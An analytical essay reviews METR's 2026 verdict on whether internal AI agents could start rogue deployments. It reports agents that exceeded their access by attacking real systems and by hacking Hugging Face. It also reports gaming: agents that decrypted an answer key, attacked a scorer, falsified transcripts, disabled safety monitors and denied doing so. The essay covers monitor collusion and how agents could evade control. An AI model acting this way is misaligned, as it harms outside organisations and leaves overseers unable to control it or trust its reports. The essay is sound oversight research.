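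Later tests produced behaviour that looks more like the early stages of a rogue deployment. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) describes cyber evaluations by the UK government's AI Security Institute using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and tried to persuade its maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. One agent left public instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. Unlike in the GPT-3.5 case, the agent's resources remained available after its run ended.

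The institute said that nobody had instructed the agent to deceive and that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. This supports the claim that an ordinary task can give an agent a motive to deceive. But the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. It also remained unsure how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test.

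Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cyber evaluation runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation through a misconfigured test environment. Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems were real and kept attacking. Mythos 5 noted that its actions would be a real attack, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. An internal research model concluded that the target was real and stopped, although Anthropic said that even this model had gone further than the company would have liked. Opus 4.7's behaviour is the clearest sign that a model was willing to cause harm to complete a task, whereas Mythos 5's may have been partly due to confusion.

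Companies and evaluators can also disagree about what such behaviour means. Opus 4.6 recognised a web research benchmark and decrypted its answer key. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*, Anthropic treated the episode as a warning about how far a model may go to complete a task, not as an alignment failure. That warning seems more important for judging the risk of a rogue deployment than whether the episode counts as an alignment failure.

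Cotra thinks agents that cheat may not have to change much to develop a lasting motive. She helped investigate the July attack on Hugging Face, in which some OpenAI agents sacrificed their own tasks to help a group cheat. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) argues that another increase in cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness as large as the one seen in that attack could motivate agents to try very hard to maintain a hidden deployment. A commenter on the post suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found communication and concealment useful. That may be how the behaviour began, but it does not easily explain why an agent would give up its own task to help others.

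METR proposes that companies log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Researchers would rerun the models in similar situations to see whether they would do something more severe. They would also search the training data for similar behaviour and, in the most thorough investigations, remove parts of that data to see how the model's behaviour changed. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

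## Safeguards, and how METR reached its verdict

An agent willing to break rules still needs access to something useful and a way to avoid being stopped. METR's evidence on opportunity therefore covered what the companies let their agents do and how well they monitored them.

Secure AI Now reports that agents often had permissions comparable to those of human employees. The 80,000 Hours podcast explains that staff commonly let an agent use their tools without approving each step, because an agent that keeps asking for permission gets much less done. It notes an important exception for model weights at Anthropic and OpenAI, where two people had to approve access, so an agent acting through one employee's account could not get the weights alone. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and the podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, knew of none at Meta.

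Agents did much of their work without human review, and METR knew of no company that strictly required human oversight of agents' actions. METR's president, Chris Painter, later explained that agents do so much, so quickly, that people often cannot supervise them in detail, and that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

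METR found that these monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied, and an agent could in principle disable or fool them. During his three weeks inside Anthropic, METR's researcher found weaknesses in the monitors, but he estimated that a current model attempting anything substantial would probably be detected within days or at most weeks. The reviewers who examined OpenAI's monitoring later in the year also found new vulnerabilities, so the weaknesses at Anthropic were probably not unusual.

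Companies mostly use their own models as monitors. If a company does not trust a model to behave, it has little reason to trust the same model to report its own misbehaviour. According to Secure AI Now, METR flagged the risk that a monitor would collude with the model it watches. Wiblin said companies could partly address this by testing whether the monitor flags made-up examples of its own misconduct. Companies were not yet doing this at scale, he said, because most did not consider collusion a current problem. The test would fail if the monitor could tell made-up examples from real ones.

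### Why written reasoning helped

METR thought monitoring was likely to work, mainly because the most advanced models had to reason in writing to do hard tasks. A language model can do only a limited number of sequential calculation steps before it produces the next piece of text, so it works through a long problem by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. METR found that the architecture of each company's most capable model made long chains of reasoning impossible without this written record. It also looked at how models performed on four benchmarks when they could not reason in writing.

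An agent would probably need a long chain of reasoning to plan how to evade a company's security. A monitor that reads the agent's chain of thought could therefore spot the plan even if each action looked innocent. This is much better for the company than having to infer the agent's intentions from its commands alone.

A model's written reasoning can still be misleading. METR ran experiments on how misleading it could be and asked the companies what they had observed. The companies also said they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. A model trained that way might learn to write an account that reads well but has little to do with how it reached its decision. Outsiders cannot easily check the companies' statements, and a company could cause the same problem unintentionally.

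The architectural argument also does not guarantee that people can understand what a model writes. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, told a Senate hearing in September that researchers studying an OpenAI model in 2025 had already seen reasoning that was partly not in English and that people could not fully understand (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He said he knew of no reliable technical solution. METR's finding for February and March can still be right, but companies could lose this protection through changes in training, even if agents get no better at scheming.

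### From the evidence to the verdict

METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly start a minimal rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not hide one of significant scale from an active company investigation, or keep one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

The conclusion that agents could start one draws on all three kinds of evidence. Agents were good enough engineers to set up machines and run other agents on them. They often had an employee's permissions, and monitoring had gaps. They had also shown that they would break rules to finish a task, both in the 44 recorded incidents and in METR's tests. 80,000 Hours says that agents could take roughly as much computing power as their human user could access and hide this from casual oversight. The foothold it describes could run about one copy of a frontier model, which gives a sense of the scale meant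 by "minimal".

METR's "plausibly" is a judgment about what agents could do, and its summary gives no probability that one would try. An agent would need broad permissions, access to an unmonitored place and a reason to want more computing power, all at the same time. Each of these conditions seems fairly common, but METR's evidence does not establish how often they occur together. The evidence on motive is the weakest, since an agent that cheats might never think of starting a hidden copy of itself.

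METR was more confident that agents could not hide a large deployment from investigators. An investigator could compare the agent's transcript with cloud logs, billing records and network activity, and a single inconsistency might expose the operation. Agents in METR's tests made obvious mistakes in this kind of concealment, including giving incoherent justifications. The conclusion therefore rests mainly on the agents' weak strategic judgement, and also on their need to reason in writing.

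This conclusion applies only once someone is investigating. METR did not say that a company would promptly notice a large deployment and investigate it. The estimate of days or weeks offers a little evidence on this point, but it comes from one researcher at one company, and METR had no equivalent estimate for the other three.

Surviving a determined shutdown would be even harder. An agent would have to keep its access, create backups and coordinate with them, perhaps for weeks, while the company controlled the machines it was running on. METR argues that agents that make serious errors of judgement could not get through such a long series of steps. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the company gives the shutdown high priority. If the evidence were ambiguous, a company might hesitate to interrupt work that depends on the same systems.

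Better monitoring would strengthen both limits on robustness, but METR did not find that the companies' safeguards alone would be enough against a more capable agent. METR could therefore be fairly confident about March while expecting the situation to worsen within months.

### Starker readings

Some accounts of the report made the finding sound more certain than METR did. 80,000 Hours said METR had concluded that models at all four companies already had everything they needed to begin small rogue deployments, in pursuit of "their own independent goals". This leaves out METR's word "plausibly". It also suggests more about motive than METR's evidence supports, since the main goal Wiblin goes on to describe is getting enough computing power to complete an assigned task. Later in the episode, he says more carefully that a model might be able to start a small deployment if it inherited enough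 permissions and found a gap in the monitoring.

Futurism opened by saying that the research suggests people can expect AI going rogue "to become the norm". METR forecast how difficult rogue deployments would be to find and stop, not how common they would be. Futurism later quoted both limits on what agents could do. It also quoted METR's forecast with its condition, that robustness would rise "absent stronger alignment, security, and monitoring".

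Secure AI Now kept the word "plausible" and reported that METR did not think current agents could take over. But it also said that six months earlier, agents did not have plausible means, motive and opportunity. This may be true, but the pilot was METR's first assessment of this kind, so there was no earlier one to compare it with.

### The forecast and the Hugging Face attack

Less than two months after METR published its forecast, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a particular software vulnerability and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that OpenAI had not enabled internet access and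 did not intend the agents to communicate.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt write that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, but Liu reports that Painter told senators the number was about 10,000. By either count, most agents never used the board, though perhaps only because they did not find it.

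The agents soon found a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way. They began looking for a general way to fool or tamper with the scorer, which led to the attack. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the scorer worked. This differs from OpenAI's early account, relayed by The Decoder, that the agents had broken in to steal solutions.

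OpenAI had never implemented the transcript check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed. Instead, they spent days trying to defeat it. They had inferred the check from the benchmark's own paper, which was reasonable, so the mistake is not clearly further evidence of poor judgement about adversaries.

The attack fits METR's earlier account of motive quite well. The agents broke rules to get credit for tasks, many of which they could not complete honestly. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that recognised the attack was outside the scope of their tasks and joined anyway. This behaviour can be explained without assuming that the agents wanted lasting power.

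But the agents cooperated on a scale that METR's summary of the spring evidence does not mention. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to the coordinator. Cotra stressed that some agents also put their own tasks at risk for the group. Platformer reports that the investigators found only three to six examples of agents even briefly considering whether to alert a human to the hacking.

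The July agents were also better at falsifying records. In the incidents METR collected for the pilot, no agent had effectively erased evidence from its transcript. In July, agents successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, though every case they saw was small in scale. The figure is approximate because the investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The investigators still learned a great deal from the July agents' written reasoning about what those agents had been trying to do, but that reasoning did not lead OpenAI to stop the attack in time.

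Whether this was a rogue deployment in METR's sense is debatable. OpenAI had launched the agents itself, so it knew they were running and had permitted that. But it had not permitted the message board or the attack, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Several hundred agents working together for days is also well beyond what most people would call minimal.

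The attack therefore gives METR's forecast some support, particularly on scale and on how long agents could act before their developer understood what was happening. It is much weaker evidence of robustness in the strict sense. The agents were not hiding from an active company investigation for most of this time, and there is no record of them surviving a high-priority shutdown. Activity fell after many agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not determine. Nobody ran the spring models under the same conditions, so the attack cannot show how much had changed since March.

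The conditions also differed from ordinary internal use. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* says the models ran without their usual guardrails, and TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI described "reduced safeguards". Evaluators reduce safeguards to learn what a model can do when it does not refuse. The agents were assigned to hack, and many had impossible tasks, which are known to make cheating much more common. An agent helping an employee with ordinary code would usually be under less pressure to attack anything.

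The test was not a worst case in every respect, though. OpenAI had tried to isolate these agents from one another and from the internet, while an agent doing ordinary internal work may have fewer barriers to cross because it already holds an employee's permissions. The attack shows how far some agents would go when their safeguards were weaker and their tasks very hard, but not how often agents would do this in normal work.

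The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that in October 2026 two OpenAI agents weakened internal monitoring during routine coding tasks. One suppressed security alerts, and the other removed a safety monitor and then wrongly denied doing so. These incidents were much smaller than the July attack but closer to the situation METR assessed in the spring. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI was still trying to determine whether the models were overzealous in following instructions or tended to evade monitoring.

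### Investigating the causes

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If training has taught agents to treat safeguards as obstacles, they will look for another vulnerability after one is fixed. Companies therefore need to know what produced the behaviour as well as how the agents escaped.

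METR published its proposal for independent investigations on 28 July. According to The Decoder, researchers would rerun the models, search their training data, and establish which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning changed during the incident and whether copies of a model had colluded. They would also judge whether the company's planned fixes would address the cause. They would need access to complete transcripts and to staff. Narrower investigations could give the public the basic facts sooner.

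In the August investigation, the three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI gave them more data when they pointed out gaps. They could say a lot about how the agents behaved, but the agreed scope left out earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's planned remediation, both of which matter for finding a root cause and knowing whether the company has fixed it. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction.

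By October METR was also investigating incidents in which Anthropic's models had reached outside systems, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The companies still had considerable control over what outsiders could examine and publish.

METR took its concerns to the Senate on 30 September. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, his written statement to a Homeland Security subcommittee, Painter (2026) said that policymakers needed reliable information about what AI systems had actually done. At the hearing he described the Hugging Face hack as "just an offshoot" of the agents' more ambitious goal, Liu reports. He urged the government and companies to tell the public more about what frontier models can do, how well safeguards work and when agents misbehave, according to Krishnan. Senator Andy Kim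 raised the concern that companies may never report many incidents. Several senators supported more public reporting, but the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

More reporting would help fill the gaps in METR's incident catalogue, but it would not give investigators the right to enter a company or see its training data. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, want a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and work with outside groups such as METR. As far as they know, everyone who examined the Hugging Face incident did so with OpenAI's consent. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, but they said no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts and OpenAI's conduct.
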